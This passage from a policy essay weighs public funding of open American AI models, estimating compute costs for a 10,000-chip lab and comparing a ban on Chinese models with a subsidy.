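The best-known proposal to pay for training is the ATOM Project (American Truly Open Models), which Nathan Lambert launched in August 2025. It calls for American labs devoted to open models, with access to 10,000 or more of the latest AI chips. Lambert's goal that summer was to have a fully open model within two years that was as good as the leading public models of mid-2025. In a July 2025 interview, he said the cost would be a small fraction of what the big labs spend and cheap insurance against dependence on China (TBPN Digest's *America needs its own DeepSeek* (2025)).

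At $2.20 an hour, renting 10,000 H100s for a year would cost

10,000 × 8,760 × $2.20 ≈ $193 million

before salaries and data. That is about what Anthropic spends on compute and infrastructure in two days, but more than the whole five-year award to Ai2. The chips would supply 88 million chip-hours, enough for 11 runs like Inkling's or a quarter of one like Grok 4's. If experiments took 82% of the time, as Ai2 estimates they can, the lab could complete about two final runs of Inkling's size a year. Newer chips would do more but cost more to rent.

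Lambert's original goal looks affordable on these numbers. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4, one of the leading models of July 2025, using less than a tenth of the computation such a lab could perform in a year, though Moonshot had an experienced team and could build on its own earlier work. American companies have since released open-weight models stronger than those of mid-2025, so full openness is the part of the goal that still needs public money. Keeping up with the frontier would cost far more, and the cost would rise every year.

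### Who could build under each policy

A ban on Chinese models would mostly hurt developers that adapt existing models, such as Cursor, and the harm would be immediate. It would not give anyone the chips to train a replacement. American developers of open weights would gain customers but might become less generous with their releases, since Zuckerberg cited Chinese competition as one reason for Meta's return to open release. Closed labs could charge more because their customers would have fewer alternatives.

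A subsidy works more slowly, and its effect depends on who receives it. One lab with 10,000 chips could publish a strong model that thousands of companies adapt, but only its own staff would learn to train at that scale. If the same chips were divided among 400 research groups, each group would get about 219,000 chip-hours a year, just enough to repeat the pre-training of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Many more people would know how to build a model, but none of those models would replace Kimi K3.
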